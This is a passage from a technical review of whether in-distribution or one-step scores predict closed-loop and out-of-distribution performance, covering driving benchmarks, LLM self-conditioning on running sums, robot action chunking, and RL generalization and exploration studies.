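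| SparseDriveV2 | 98.5 | 98.4 | 95.0 | 88.6 | 92.0 | 89.2 |
| DriveSuprim | 98.6 | 98.6 | 95.5 | 91.3 | 93.5 | 83.0 |

The Spearman correlation between the last two columns is 0.90. Three methods (UniAD, Hydra-MDP and Hydra-NeXt) appear in both of the paper's comparisons. Displacement error ranks them in the reverse of their closed-loop order, while the NAVSIM score ranks them correctly. So the choice of open-loop measure matters a great deal, and closed-loop driving may be predictable even when one measure correlates weakly with it.

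The two rankings have a correlation of 0.90, but NAVSIM scores predict closed-loop driving scores only roughly. A straight line fitted to the eight pairs of scores has an R² of 0.75. It overestimates SafeDrive's driving score by about 12 points and underestimates SparseDriveV2's by 9. WoTE and VADv2 differ by one point on NAVSIM but by more than 14 in closed loop.

SafeDrive ranks third on NAVSIM but fifth in closed-loop driving. Wang and colleagues think it is too cautious. It scores best on avoiding collisions, staying on the road and keeping its distance, but makes less progress than SparseDriveV2. They argue that Bench2Drive lowers the score for slow driving, multiplying it by 0.70 each time.

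The figures do not support this well. Two of the methods that overtake SafeDrive in closed loop, Hydra-NeXt and VADv2, make less progress than it does on NAVSIM. According to the paper, the scoring protocol behind these eight driving scores also reports slow driving separately and relaxes the time limit, so the 0.70 penalty should not have affected them. Caution may explain why SafeDrive trails SparseDriveV2 and DriveSuprim, but it does not convincingly explain why it trails Hydra-NeXt and VADv2.

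SafeDrive beats Hydra-NeXt and VADv2 on all four NAVSIM measures in the table, so any formula that rewards each of those measures would rank it above both, whatever the weights. Wang and colleagues propose a simpler formula, *NC* × *DAC* × *EP*, which also reaches 0.90 on these eight methods but cannot fix this error either. NAVSIM's averages do not capture whatever holds SafeDrive back.

There are several possible causes. On Bench2Drive, other traffic reacts to the car, small deviations can accumulate over a whole route, and software has to convert the planned path into steering, throttle and brake commands. Wang and colleagues call this accumulation a snowball effect and treat it as a possible cause, but their data cannot separate it from the others. NAVSIM also uses recordings of real roads while Bench2Drive uses a simulator, and a method's two scores may come from networks with different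 training data. The comparison therefore doesn't isolate the change from open loop to closed loop, because the environment changes too.

The relation may be tighter among similar models. According to Wang and colleagues, a team at Waymo, a driverless-taxi company, found that open-loop loss and closed-loop failure rates follow a power law as one family of models grows, but that this relation breaks down across architectures. The breakdown would match the separate lines that Miller and colleagues found for different families of classifiers. But the Waymo finding is reported here second-hand, and eight assorted methods are too few to check it.

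Waymo's own report, *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (2025), fits the curve

$$L(C) = aC^{b} + L_\infty$$

to prediction loss, where *C* is the computing power used in training and *L*∞ is a floor that more computing power does not lower. It fits similar curves to open-loop distance errors, but cautions that establishing a power law for them would take a study over many more orders of magnitude.

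Closed-loop results can also improve regularly within a family of models. *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026) trained driving models on increasing amounts of data, with three random seeds each, and ran them in a simulator on unseen scenarios. For models that copied recorded driving, the closed-loop measures followed a curved power law that flattened after about 20,000 scenes. Models trained by trial and error also closely followed a curved power law. A forecaster could use these curves to predict the results of the next model in the same family, at least until the curves flatten. However, the curves relate driving performance to the amount of training data, and do not show that an open-loop score would predict it as well.

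### A running sum

Driving comparisons do not show what causes the gap, because too much changes between the two tests. Sinha and colleagues built a task for language models in which they could change one thing at a time. The model receives a dictionary that maps common five-letter words to whole numbers between −99 and 99. At each turn it gets a word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total. The task requires no planning or outside knowledge.

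The models tested came from two families, Qwen3 and Gemma3, had 4 to 32 billion parameters, and answered without any intermediate reasoning. All but the two smallest were almost perfect on the first turn. Even the best model's chance of answering every turn correctly fell below 50% within 15 turns. If accuracy were constant, that would imply about 95.5% per turn or less, well below the first-turn result. Larger models sustained longer runs of correct answers, although most models had nearly the same first-turn score.

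So accuracy per turn declines as the task goes on. Part of the decline could come from the growing length of the text the model has to read, and part from mistakes in that text. Sinha and colleagues score each turn by whether the model adds the right number to its previous total, even if that total was wrong, so an early mistake does not automatically make later turns count as errors.

To separate the effect of text length from that of earlier errors, the researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones containing a chosen share of errors, kept the text the same length, and measured accuracy at turn 100. With a fully correct history, any remaining drop in accuracy must come from length. Accuracy fell further as the share of errors rose, an effect the paper calls *self-conditioning*.

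This manipulation is a controlled version of the shift that a policy's own actions cause. It changes only the record of earlier answers and keeps the dictionary, the rule and the next word the same. However, the artificial errors may not resemble the ones a model would make by itself.

Larger models such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3, which have more than 200 billion parameters, were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the history was correct, but their accuracy still fell as the history filled with errors. The Qwen3 models did not show this effect with their "thinking" mode on, which uses reinforcement learning to train them to reason before they answer. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed stable even when every earlier answer was wrong.

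This may be because reinforcement learning trained the models to get the task right instead of producing the most likely continuation of the text. Another possible reason is that the models do not see their earlier reasoning and work out each turn from scratch, since their reasoning did not refer back to previous answers. Prompting ordinary models to reason step by step did not remove the effect.

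Ordinary models kept going for longer when Sinha and colleagues showed them only the most recent turns. This works here because the last total contains everything the model needs, but it would fail in a task where early information matters at the end. Asking models to check their earlier answers helped the Gemma3 models at first, but the checking used up the available text length. The Qwen3 thinking models made arithmetic errors in the checks.

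These results suggest that forecasters should fit separate lines from first-turn accuracy to success over long runs for models with and without a trained reasoning stage. They also show that a near-perfect one-step score is a poor guide to how a model will do over many steps. In another test, models received many words at once and could reason before answering. GPT-5 handled 2,176 additions with at least 80% accuracy, and Gemini 2.5 Pro handled 120. Under the product model, these lengths imply step accuracies of about 99.99% and 99.8%, which a short test would not distinguish. Both models date from 2025, so newer ones may be even closer to 100%.

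It is less clear how often self-conditioning matters in practice. Sinha and colleagues read annotated records of failed runs on agent benchmarks and judged that something similar had happened in about 20% of failures on GAIA, 33% on WebShop and 48% on ALFWorld. For example, an agent might keep rewording the same fruitless search. The figures are rough because whether a step was a mistake is often a matter of opinion, and an agent may repeat itself simply because the task is too hard.

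### Pauses that a robot cannot count

Compounding errors are also the usual explanation for the success of action chunking. Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics*, tested this explanation against another. (Their "open-loop execution" is different from open-loop evaluation: the robot really acts, but it doesn't use new observations until it has finished a sequence of actions.)

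Their policies took only the two most recent observations as input and predicted the next 15 actions. The team varied how many of those actions the robot executed before it observed again, from 1 to 15. The four simulated tasks were attaching a leg to a tabletop, pushing a T-shaped block into place, fitting a gear, and doing a set of kitchen chores.

When the policies had learned from human demonstrations, success first rose and then fell as the robot executed more actions at a time. Zeng and colleagues then replaced the humans with automated experts whose next action depended only on information the policy also had. Policies trained on these experts did best when the robot took a new observation after every action. In the tabletop task, the team then gave the automated expert some human-like habits, such as pauses of hidden length and a varying number of attempts to line up the leg. With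 these habits in the data, executing several actions at a time was best again.

Pauses are hard to imitate because the policy can't tell how long it has been waiting. Suppose every demonstration contains ten identical frames, and the expert waits after the first nine and moves after the tenth. A policy that always waits matches the expert's action at nine of the ten steps but never finishes the task. A policy that moves with probability one in ten at each step matches the expert's frequencies exactly, but it waits more than 20 steps about 12% of the time. If the policy instead predicts the whole pause just before it begins and executes that prediction without using new frames, it waits the right number of steps.

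In this example, the one-step score is misleading because the robot's memory lacks something the expert knew, even though the robot has never left the states in the demonstrations. This problem is different from compounding error and needs a different fix, but a poor result over whole episodes does not show which of the two is responsible.

Zeng and colleagues also tried to reduce compounding errors directly in the tabletop task. If these errors were the main reason for executing long sequences, reducing them should have made it best to look frequently. With only 100 demonstrations, even the policy that copied the memoryless expert did best when it executed four actions at a time, which supports the usual explanation. Increasing the number of demonstrations from 200 to 1,000 only slightly changed the best number of actions to execute at a time.

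They then ran three rounds of a method related to DAgger. In each round, a person marked where failed runs went wrong, and the automated expert supplied 40 corrections from those moments. This shifted the copy of the memoryless expert slightly toward frequent looking but did not noticeably shift the copy of the expert with human-like habits.

Compounding error therefore mattered in this task mostly when data were scarce. Zeng and colleagues expect the same in their other tasks but tested only one. Zhang and colleagues had earlier found, on a different task, that long sequences helped even with a fully visible, memoryless expert. Zeng and colleagues suggest that a small training set or that expert's low success rate could explain the difference. The training set explanation fits their own result with 100 demonstrations, but they did not rerun the earlier experiment.

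Policies that remembered more observations had much less need to execute long sequences of actions. With 1,000 demonstrations in the tabletop task, the best policies remembered 12 to 20 observations, executed fewer than four actions at a time and succeeded in 93.2% of episodes. The best policy that remembered two observations executed six actions at a time and succeeded in 90.6%.

On a real two-armed robot that had to shake a single pill out of a bottle, the success rates were as follows.

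| Observations in memory | 2 actions at a time | 4 actions | 8 actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 60% | 75% |
| 8 | 90% | 80% | 60% |
| 12 | 75% | 70% | 60% |

Each rate comes from 20 trials, so the 95% interval around 90% runs from 70% to 97% and overlaps the interval around 75%. The reversal between the first two rows is stronger evidence than any single rate. Results were similar in a second real task, sliding a paper slip into a small bag.

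The choice of checkpoint mattered here too. Policies of this type often perform best in closed loop after their error on held-out demonstrations has begun to rise, so the policy with the lowest one-step error is not reliably the best. In the pill task, the last checkpoint had a success rate up to 40% lower than an earlier one. Policies that took observations more often generally did better with earlier checkpoints.

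This mismatch may shrink with more data. Zeng and colleagues cite results from two robotics companies, Generalist and Sunday Robotics, which suggest that validation loss strongly predicts closed-loop performance once the training set is large enough. Both results come from the companies' blog posts about their own models. If they hold up elsewhere, experiments with a few hundred demonstrations understate how well one-step scores predict episode results for the largest robot policies.

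## Experiments that score many trained policies before and after a shift

A few research groups have trained many policies and scored each one both in its training environment and in a changed one. Their results are the closest counterparts in control to the classifier plots. Each policy's score is an average over episodes, and policies with the same average can behave very differently.

### What an average return hides

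Clary, Foley and colleagues (2019), in *Let's Play Again*, trained agents on five Atari games with three learning algorithms, using ten random seeds for each combination. Each trained agent then played 100 games. On Q\*bert, the scores of agents trained with the A2C algorithm formed two clusters, and the mean, about 2,425, was among the rarest scores. The scores of agents trained with the other two algorithms did not form two clusters, so the game itself is probably not the cause.

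On Breakout, one group of agents had scores that covered nearly the whole range possible in the first level. Their mean was 209.3, with a standard error of 3.2. If that error comes from all 1,000 games, a typical game ended about 100 points from the mean. Researchers could therefore plot the group's average return precisely but still be unable to predict the score of a single game.

Clary and colleagues also warn about choosing the best of several agents. The highest of many noisy scores is usually partly due to luck, and choosing by it favors agents whose results vary most. An agent chosen this way will tend to fall below the trend line on a new test, even if the shift affects it no more than the others.

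Rahn, D'Oro and colleagues (2023), in *Policy Optimization in a Noisy Neighborhood*, looked for differences between policies with equal returns. They collected 600 policies for controlling simulated bodies, taking ten checkpoints from each of 20 training runs with each of three algorithms (PPO, SAC and TD3). They made 1,000 copies of each policy, gave each copy one further training update, each on different data, and ran it for 1,000 steps. The physics and the policies were deterministic, so differences in return between copies of the same policy came only from the updates.

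Block and colleagues had seen similar swings in policies that copied an expert, whereas these policies learned from reward. To measure how often an update ruins a policy, Rahn and colleagues define a *left-tail probability*. If *Y* is the return after an update, and its mode is its most common value, then

$$\mathrm{LTP} = \Pr\left[\,0 \le Y < \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{mode}(Y)\,\right].$$

On Ant, a four-legged body, policies with similar mean returns had very different spreads and left-tail probabilities. For some policies, up to about 10% of updates cut the return by more than half. On Hopper, a one-legged body, one policy had a fast, curved gait that often failed after an update. Another policy with about the same return had an upright gait that could be slower but was very stable.

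Rahn and colleagues paired successful and failing copies of the same policy, compared their rewards step by step, and found that the failures were sudden. In nearly all pairs, both copies earned reward at almost the same rate until the failing one made a misstep. On Walker2d the misstep ended the episode. On HalfCheetah the body got stuck in a position that earned little reward, although it sometimes recovered.

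Policies with similar returns can also differ in fragility. Rahn and colleagues moved a policy's weights to a more stable region while keeping a comparable return. If fragile policies also suffer more when the environment changes, two policies with equal ID returns could have very different OOD returns. Rahn and colleagues raise this possibility for moves from a simulator to a real robot, but a small change to the weights differs from a change of floor or lighting.

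The training method matters too. *Continual Reinforcement Learning with Neuroevolution* (2026) takes policies that had solved a task and measures how far their weights can be moved at random before half of the altered copies can no longer do it. On simple control and grid-world problems, policies trained with evolution strategies, which try many random variations of the weights, tolerated changes 2.2 to 5.7 times as large as PPO policies did. The ratio depends on the thresholds used.

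It is unclear how much of this irregularity is unavoidable. *Fractal Landscapes in Policy Optimization* (Wang, Herbert and Gao, 2023) shows that in some control problems the return can vary so roughly with the policy's weights that it has no gradient to follow. But *Is High Variance Unavoidable in RL?* (Bjorck, Gomes and Weinberger, 2021) found that much of the variation between training runs on camera-based control came from runs that failed to learn at all. One cause was an unstable network design, and a simple normalization inside the network was surprisingly effective against it.

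Feedback may also smooth the return. In *Visualizing Movement Control Optimization Landscapes* (2019), the return from a fixed sequence of joint forces became a noisier function of those forces as the sequence got longer. The returns of policies, which react to what happens, formed smooth, almost round peaks. But each point in these plots is an average over ten episodes, which could hide occasional falls.

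### A robot finger and unfamiliar colors

Much work on shifted environments reports only an average drop in performance. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025) tests agents on 32 variations of 17 Atari games, focusing on simplified versions, and finds that performance falls on most of them. Researchers need scores from before and after a change for many separate policies to learn whether the best agents stay best.

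Träuble, Dittadi and colleagues (2021), in *The Role of Pretrained Representations for the OOD Generalization of RL Agents*, scored 11,520 policies before and after a shift. The policies control a simulated robot finger with three joints, in a bowl-shaped arena that holds a cube. The finger has to reach the cube in one task and push it to a goal in the other. An *encoder* compresses each camera image into ten numbers. The policy receives these numbers, the joint angles and speeds, and, in the pushing task, the goal position.

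The team trained 240 encoders on simulated images with cubes of eight colors, then froze them. The policies learned by trial and error with cubes of four of those colors. The team trained 20 policies on each encoder for reaching (4,800 policies) and ten on each of 96 encoders for pushing (960 policies). They then trained both sets again with *L1 regularization*, a penalty on the size of the weights in the first layer of the policy's network.

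Each policy's score in an environment was its average reward over 200 episodes. With the four remaining colors, which the encoder had seen but the policy had not, ID reward correlated with OOD reward on both tasks, especially among the regularized policies. With colors that were also new to the encoder, the two did not correlate.

A test requiring much less computing did predict the OOD reward. Träuble and colleagues trained small networks to read facts such as the cube's position and rotation from the encoder's ten numbers, then measured the networks' error on images with the same kind of color shift. The test requires labeled images from the new conditions, but no robot. Training a reaching policy takes about 1,000 times as much computing as this test, and training a pushing policy takes about ten times as much as training a reaching policy.

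For reaching with colors new to the encoder, the rank correlation between this test and OOD reward was about 0.8 for the ordinary policies and about 0.9 for the regularized ones. The correlation came mostly from how well the small networks could still locate the cube. Measures of an encoder's performance on familiar images did not help predict reward with the new colors.

Policies that share an encoder also share its errors on a new color, so the 4,800 policies in the reaching experiment are closer to 240 independent cases than to 4,800.

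A new shape caused fewer problems than a new color. The team replaced the cube with a sphere, which no encoder had seen, and tested 960 reaching policies. Every policy got within 5 cm of the sphere on average with the training colors, and almost 70% did with colors new to the encoder.

The team also ran 960 of the policies on the real robot without further training. Policies that handled new colors well in simulation tended to do better on the robot too, although each policy ran for only about two episodes, or just over 2,000 in total.

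Regularization generally raised OOD reward but lowered ID reward, slightly in the reaching task and considerably in the pushing task. It therefore moved policies off any shared line on which OOD reward rises with ID reward. By contrast, changing model size, training time or the amount of data moved Miller and colleagues' CIFAR-10 classifiers along a single rising line.

### Range restriction at the ID ceiling

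The reaching policies' near-perfect training scores would by themselves weaken any correlation with ID reward. Statisticians call this *range restriction*. Suppose the true relation on probit axes is a line with slope *b*, the ID scores have standard deviation σ, and the scatter around the line has standard deviation *s*. Then

$$R^2 = \frac{b^2\sigma^2}{b^2\sigma^2 + s^2}.$$

With *b* = 1 and *s* = 0.3, the same line gives very different values of R²:

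| Spread of ID scores (σ) | Typical error of a forecast from the line (*s*) | R² |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.92 |
| 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.31 |
| 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.10 |

The forecasts are equally accurate in all three groups. R² falls because the policies in the last group hardly differ in ID score, so guessing the group's average OOD score for every policy is almost as accurate as using the line. Rank correlation has the same problem, because small amounts of noise determine the order of nearly equal scores.

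Range restriction is unlikely to fully explain Träuble and colleagues' result. For the same reaching policies, with the same narrow range of ID scores, ID reward did correlate with reward on colors from the encoder's training data. On the pushing task, where ID scores varied more, ID reward still did not correlate with reward on colors new to the encoder. The scatter around any line must therefore have been larger with the new colors.

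Scoring policies of very different quality would test this more directly. Träuble and colleagues saved checkpoints at four points in training to study how quickly policies learn with different encoders. A plot of ID against OOD reward that included the early checkpoints would cover a much wider range of ID scores. If a clear line appeared, researchers could still use ID reward to tell weak policies from strong ones, even if they could not use it to rank the strong ones.

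### Fifteen vision models on ten tasks

Burns, Witzel and colleagues (2023), in *What Makes Pre-Trained Visual Representations Successful for Robust Manipulation?*, studied robot arms whose cameras feed into existing vision models. They compared 15 models: five ResNets, which pass small filters over an image, and ten vision transformers (ViTs), which divide it into patches and use a mechanism called attention to weigh the patches against one another.

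The ten simulated tasks included opening a microwave, turning a knob, hammering a nail and fitting a ring onto a peg. For each task, the team froze the vision model and trained a small network on top of it by behavior cloning from ten demonstrations. They used three random seeds and two camera angles, which gave 60 policies per vision model across the ten tasks.

They tested every policy in its training environment and under ten changes to lighting, textures or the number of distracting objects. The full study covered 900 policies and about 9,000 simulated evaluations under shift. Each vision model's point on the final plots is an average over 6,000 runs, so little of the scatter can come from running too few episodes.

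Models with higher ID success generally had higher OOD success, but some were far from the trend. With one ViT, trained mainly on videos of people handling objects, average success fell from 39.9% ID to 6.6% OOD. Burns and colleagues conclude that ID success does not predict OOD success for ViTs. Their plots may resemble the classifier results with weaker correlations.

A better predictor was how well a ViT's attention picks out objects. Burns and colleagues compared the area that received attention in ordinary photographs with the area the object occupied. Their score, the *Jaccard index*, is the area the two share divided by the total area they cover. Among the ViTs, it correlated strongly and positively with OOD success. The models with the highest scores also remained the most successful as the team added distracting objects.

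These correlations are based on few models. With ten models, the 95% interval is about −0.2 to 0.9 for an observed correlation of 0.5, and about 0.6 to 1.0 for one of 0.9. Burns and colleagues also compared four possible predictors, and chance can inflate the strongest of several correlations. They report a promising correlation among ResNets between OOD success and reliance on shape over texture, but had the necessary data for only three.

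They checked the attention result on a real two-armed robot that had to pick up a screwdriver under new lighting and from new positions. The robot succeeded in four of ten attempts with a vision model that had a high segmentation score, and never with a model designed for control. If the two models were equally good, all four successes would go to the first about 4% of the time. The result supports their account, but the test compares only two models, which differ in more than their attention.

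Models with different pretraining also generalized differently. R3M and VIP, two ResNets pretrained on videos of human activity for use in robotics, did very well in the training environments but poorly after the shifts. A ViT trained to classify ImageNet pictures did better than R3M under shift. This resembles the separate lines for different families of classifiers, except that here the models pretrained for robotics lost more of their advantage.

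### Visual errors and sequential errors

The failed predictions could come from the visual shift or from the fact that a policy's errors affect what it sees next. In the experiment of Träuble and colleagues, most of the evidence points to the visual shift. A cube's color doesn't change the physics, the correct action or the length of the episode. Their training figures work out to about 170 decisions per reaching episode and 330 per pushing episode. If episodes of that length were enough to destroy the correlation, it should also have disappeared with the colors the encoder was trained on.

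The success of the test on still images supports the same conclusion, since no action in that test affects the next image. The color change was the same for every policy, but each encoder turned it into a different error in the cube's apparent position, so the policies effectively faced different shifts. Classifiers have a similar problem on the Camelyon17 slides, where a new hospital's stain causes wide scatter even though there is no sequence of decisions.

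However, errors had little chance to compound in the reaching task. The cube stays in place, and a finger that moves the wrong way can usually turn back. The success measure gives credit for partial progress, so one mistake does not ruin an episode. In the terms of Ross and colleagues, the task is highly recoverable. A correlation that holds over 170 such decisions might not hold over as many decisions by a walking robot that can fall over. Correlations between encoder quality and reward were generally weaker for pushing. This might reflect its longer episodes and more complicated contact with the cube, but the pushing experiment also used fewer encoders.

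Compounding errors may have mattered more in the experiments of Burns and colleagues. Their policies learned from ten expert demonstrations, which probably contained few examples of recovering from mistakes, so a policy that misjudged a handle's position because of a new texture may have been unable to correct itself. The fall in success rate from 39.9% to 6.6% could therefore reflect both visual errors and the failure to recover from them, and success rates alone can't separate the two.

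Researchers could separate the effects of vision from those of making decisions in sequence by recording images and correct actions under the new conditions, then measuring each policy's one-step error on the recordings and its closed-loop success rate. If one-step errors before and after the shift fell on a line but success rates did not, the sequence of decisions would be the likely cause. If the one-step errors also did not fall on a line, vision would be enough to explain the result.

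Another approach changes the agent's body instead of the images it sees. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Internal Models Is Correlated with Reward* (2021) describes tests of reward-trained policies on simulated bodies with altered limb lengths and masses. The experiment also used models trained on recorded movements to predict the next state from the current state and action. These models' performance on the altered bodies correlated with the policies' loss of reward.

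This finding extends the set of useful predictors beyond vision, but both quantities come from tests after the change, so it does not show whether policies with higher ID returns still score higher after the change. If the finding holds for real machines, engineers could record a few cautious movements after a repair and check how badly the old model predicts them before risking a full run.

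## Experiments on how exploration and learned goals separate agents that train equally well

Training return measures an agent's behavior only in the situations it encounters during training. Two agents can therefore have equal returns even if one has learned much more about the rest of the environment, or has learned to pursue a goal the engineers didn't intend.

Scores from Climber, one of the Procgen video games, show how large the difference can be. *On the Importance of Exploration for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Kolter and Raileanu, 2023) lists results for eight learning algorithms, each trained on 200 levels and given the usual in-distribution test on the full range of levels. Four of the algorithms had almost the same training score.

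| Algorithm | Score on training levels | Score on the full range |
|---|---|---|
| PPG | 10.2 | 2.8 |
| EDE | 10.0 | 5.7 |
| DAAC | 10.0 | 7.8 |
| IDAAC | 10.2 | 8.3 |

Each score is an average over five training runs, and the standard deviation across runs was never above 1.1, so the differences are unlikely to be due to chance. A plot with training return on its ID axis would have made these algorithms look alike, whereas return in held-out environments would have shown their differences. Miller and colleagues measured their classifiers' ID scores on held-out images, and a plot of agents likewise needs ID scores from held-out environments.

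But held-out ID environments don't reveal every difference between agents that train equally well. Several experiments have identified causes of such differences, and some of these causes have no effect until the environment changes.

### Guessing until right

*Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues, 2021) describes a hypothetical robot that has to find the otters in a zoo. It can look through the window of every enclosure, which works 95% of the time in any zoo, or read a hand-drawn map that marks the right enclosure. If the robot trains in only a few zoos, it can learn to read all of their maps perfectly, so training favors the map. In a new zoo, it may misread the map. If it reads fewer than 95% of new maps correctly, it would do better to look through the windows, although that was the worse strategy in every training zoo.

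The map contains all the information the robot needs, so the task is fully observed in the usual sense. But a robot that has seen few maps can't tell which of several ways to read a new map is correct. Ghosh and colleagues call this *implicit partial observability*. Several environments fit the training data, and the agent doesn't know which one it is in.

If *D* is the training evidence and *P*(*M* | *D*) is the probability of environment *M* given that evidence, the expected test return of a policy is

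$$J_{\text{test}}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{M \sim P(M \mid D)}\left[\,J_M(\pi)\,\right].$$

Standard training finds a policy that is best in one environment consistent with the data, but that policy can do badly on average across all such environments. Suppose there are two possible environments. An action earns 1 per step in the first, which has a probability of 99%, and loses 199 per step in the second. Always taking that action is optimal with 99% probability, but its expected reward is −1 per step. A policy that takes the action half the time and otherwise does nothing loses half as much on average.

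Ghosh and colleagues tested the idea on a task close to ordinary image classification. An agent sees a picture of a piece of clothing and picks one of ten labels. If it guesses wrong, it loses one point and has to guess again for the same picture, up to 20 times. The episode ends when it guesses correctly.

If the agent had only one guess, it should choose the label it considers likeliest. But if it follows the same rule on every step, a wrong first guess is repeated until time runs out. Suppose that, for one picture, the evidence gives an 80% chance of "shirt" and a 20% chance of "coat". Four policies would then have these expected numbers of wrong guesses:

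| Policy | Expected wrong guesses |
|---|---|
| Always guess "shirt" | 4.0 |
| Guess at random, "shirt" 80% of the time | 1.0 |
| Guess at random, "shirt" two thirds of the time | 0.8 |
| Guess "shirt", then "coat" | 0.2 |

The last policy has to remember its previous guess. Without memory or a time limit, the best policy chooses each label with probability proportional to the square root of the label's probability, which gives the two-to-one ratio in the third row. This policy is less accurate than the first on a single guess but much better over an episode.

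Ghosh and colleagues trained an agent on 10,000 pictures with DQN, a standard algorithm, and it repeated its guesses in this way. They compared it with a version that guessed at random after a wrong first answer, and with an agent that tried the labels in order from most to least likely. All three performed equally well in training, where the first guess was right. On new pictures, the ordinary DQN agent had the lowest return.

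The DQN agent fails because its guesses are perfectly correlated, so when its first guess about a picture is wrong, the rest are too. If its first guess is right on 90% of new pictures, it solves 90% of them in 20 tries, while an agent with the same first-guess accuracy that never repeats a label solves all of them. Poor exploration can't explain the failure, because the DQN agent received a record of every possible guess for every training picture before training. Compounding errors can't explain it either, at least in the sense of one mistake leading to a harder state, because the picture never changes.

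For more complicated tasks, the team proposes LEEP, which trains four policies on overlapping samples of the training levels. A penalty keeps each policy close to a combined policy, which gives weight to any action that at least one of the four is likely to take. This makes the combined policy less likely to commit to one action where the training levels leave the right choice uncertain.

Ghosh and colleagues tested LEEP on four Procgen games, with 200 training levels and five random seeds. It had a higher test return than PPO, the standard algorithm, on Maze, Heist and Dodgeball, and about the same on BigFish. Its training return was equal or higher, and its generalization gap was smaller on all four. With only 50 Maze levels, PPO's test return fell as training went on and ended below that of a random policy, but LEEP avoided this decline.

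The PPO agents already received a bonus for acting randomly, so randomness alone does not account for the gain. Four policies trained without the penalty did better than PPO but worse than LEEP. Distral, another method that trains several linked policies, sped up learning on the training levels but did not bring the same benefit on new levels. These comparisons support LEEP's design, though they don't measure how much of PPO's failure comes from implicit partial observability.

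Jiang and colleagues found some evidence against attributing too much to an agent's uncertainty about which level it is in. When they removed that uncertainty during training by telling a DQN agent which level it was in, its training performance did not improve. The test does not show what happens on new levels, where the agent has no useful level number.

### Learning about states off the best route

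Exploration is a second explanation for differences between agents that train equally well. Jiang and colleagues' main example is a grid of 25 squares. In training, the agent always starts in the top left corner and is rewarded for reaching the top right corner. The best route runs along the top row, so an agent can get the highest possible training return without learning what to do anywhere else. In the test, the agent starts in the bottom left corner.

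The agents learn by Q-learning, which estimates *Q*(*s*, *a*), the return to expect after taking action *a* in state *s*. One group explores with the common *ε-greedy* rule, which takes a random action with probability ε and otherwise the action with the highest estimate. The other group adds a bonus for actions it has seldom tried, and chooses the action that maximizes

$$Q(s,a) + c\,\sqrt{\frac{\log t}{N(s,a)}},$$

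where *t* is the number of steps so far, *N*(*s*, *a*) counts how often the agent has taken that action in that state, and *c* sets the strength of the bonus. An action tried four times gets ten times the bonus of one tried 400 times.

Both groups quickly reached the best possible training return. From the new starting square, the ε-greedy agents did much worse on average and varied widely across 100 training runs, while the agents with the bonus reliably found the best route. Jiang and colleagues tried ten values of the exploration setting for each group and chose the value with the highest test return. The best ε was 0.9, so even agents that moved at random nine times out of ten did not explore the far squares well enough.

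The difference arose because the agents with the bonus had gathered the information that the test required. It can't come from one group learning better general features, a common explanation for generalization in agents, because these agents have no neural network and store a separate number for each state and action.

Jiang and colleagues cite a theoretical result that roughly indicates how much poor coverage slows Q-learning. The bound on the experience needed for accurate estimates everywhere is inversely proportional to how often the agent visits its least visited state-action pair. If that frequency falls from one step in 100 to one in 10,000, the bound rises a hundredfold. Estimates along the agent's usual route can be accurate much sooner.

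Jiang and colleagues got similar results when they changed the dynamics instead of the start. On a larger grid, a gust of wind pushed the agent two squares off course with 40% probability, but only during the test. An agent that had visited the squares beside its route had learned how to return to it. The benefit resembles that of DAgger in imitation learning, except that the agent reaches unfamiliar states on its own and no expert corrects it.

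Factors besides exploration mattered in the first grid. Two algorithms that update their estimates from whole episodes, policy gradient and Sarsa(λ), also did better than ε-greedy Q-learning even though their exploration was simple. They still did worse than Q-learning with the bonus.

### Exploration by disagreement

Counting visits doesn't work in a video game, where the agent hardly ever sees exactly the same picture twice. Jiang and colleagues' method for such games, EDE, uses five predictors that share most of one network. Each predictor estimates the whole distribution of returns for an action, as 200 quantiles. If θ*ᵢⱼ* is predictor *i*'s estimate of quantile *j*, and $\bar\theta_j$ is the average of the five, the method measures their disagreement as

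$$\hat\sigma^2_{\text{epi}}(s,a) = \frac{1}{5 \times 200}\sum_{j=1}^{200}\sum_{i=1}^{5}\left(\theta_{ij}(s,a)-\bar\theta_j(s,a)\right)^2 .$$

The agent adds a multiple of the square root to its estimate of the return, so it tends to take actions on which the predictors disagree. More data can reduce this disagreement. If all five predict the same wide range of returns, the formula gives zero, since the range then reflects unpredictability in the game, which more visits would not reduce. To add variety, 64 copies of the agent play at once with bonuses of different strengths.

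On the 16 Procgen games, EDE's median normalized test score was almost three times that of QR-DQN, the method it builds on. Removing either the disagreement bonus or the varied bonus strengths lowered the score. Exploring by total uncertainty, which includes uncertainty that more data can't reduce, also did much worse.

Unlike the grid experiment, this comparison does not hold training return equal. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that better exploration may have raised test scores by helping agents learn the training levels. On BigFish, for instance, EDE beat PPO both in training (27.5 to 9.2) and on the full range of levels (22.1 to 3.7).

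EDE also did badly on some games. On Miner, it scored 0.7 on the full range of levels, compared with 8.4 for PPO, and its training score was only 1.1. On Heist, EDE and PPO had similar training scores (7.2 and 7.1), but EDE had a lower test score (1.5, compared with 2.5 for PPO). An agent designed to explore more can therefore generalize worse than another with a similar training score, at least when their learning algorithms differ in other ways.

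### Colors that exploration cannot reach

An agent in the grid of Jiang and colleagues could have visited the test's starting square during training. Often, though, no action during training can lead to the test conditions, as when an agent trains in an office and is tested in a hospital with different wallpaper. In *Explore-Go*, Weltevrede, Spaan and colleagues (2024) argue that exploration can help even in these cases, by breaking misleading associations in the training data.

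Their example is a small cross-shaped grid with the goal in the middle. In each of the four training tasks, the agent starts at the end of a different arm, against a different background color. Extra passages connect the ends of the arms. On the shortest routes, the color always indicates the correct direction. An agent that sees only these routes can learn "if the background is blue, go down", which is useless on a white background. If it also sees the other arms in blue, it has to learn to use its position.

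Explore-Go begins each episode with an exploration phase of random length, after which the ordinary agent takes over. In this grid, that phase lasted up to eight random steps. The ordinary agent learned only from what happened after it took over, so it effectively started from many more places.

Over 100 training runs, PPO with Explore-Go learned more slowly than plain PPO but ended with a similar training return. It did significantly better on white backgrounds, which neither had seen. More data can't explain the difference, because Explore-Go discards the exploring steps and leaves the agent less data to learn from. Both versions used the same network design and learning rule.

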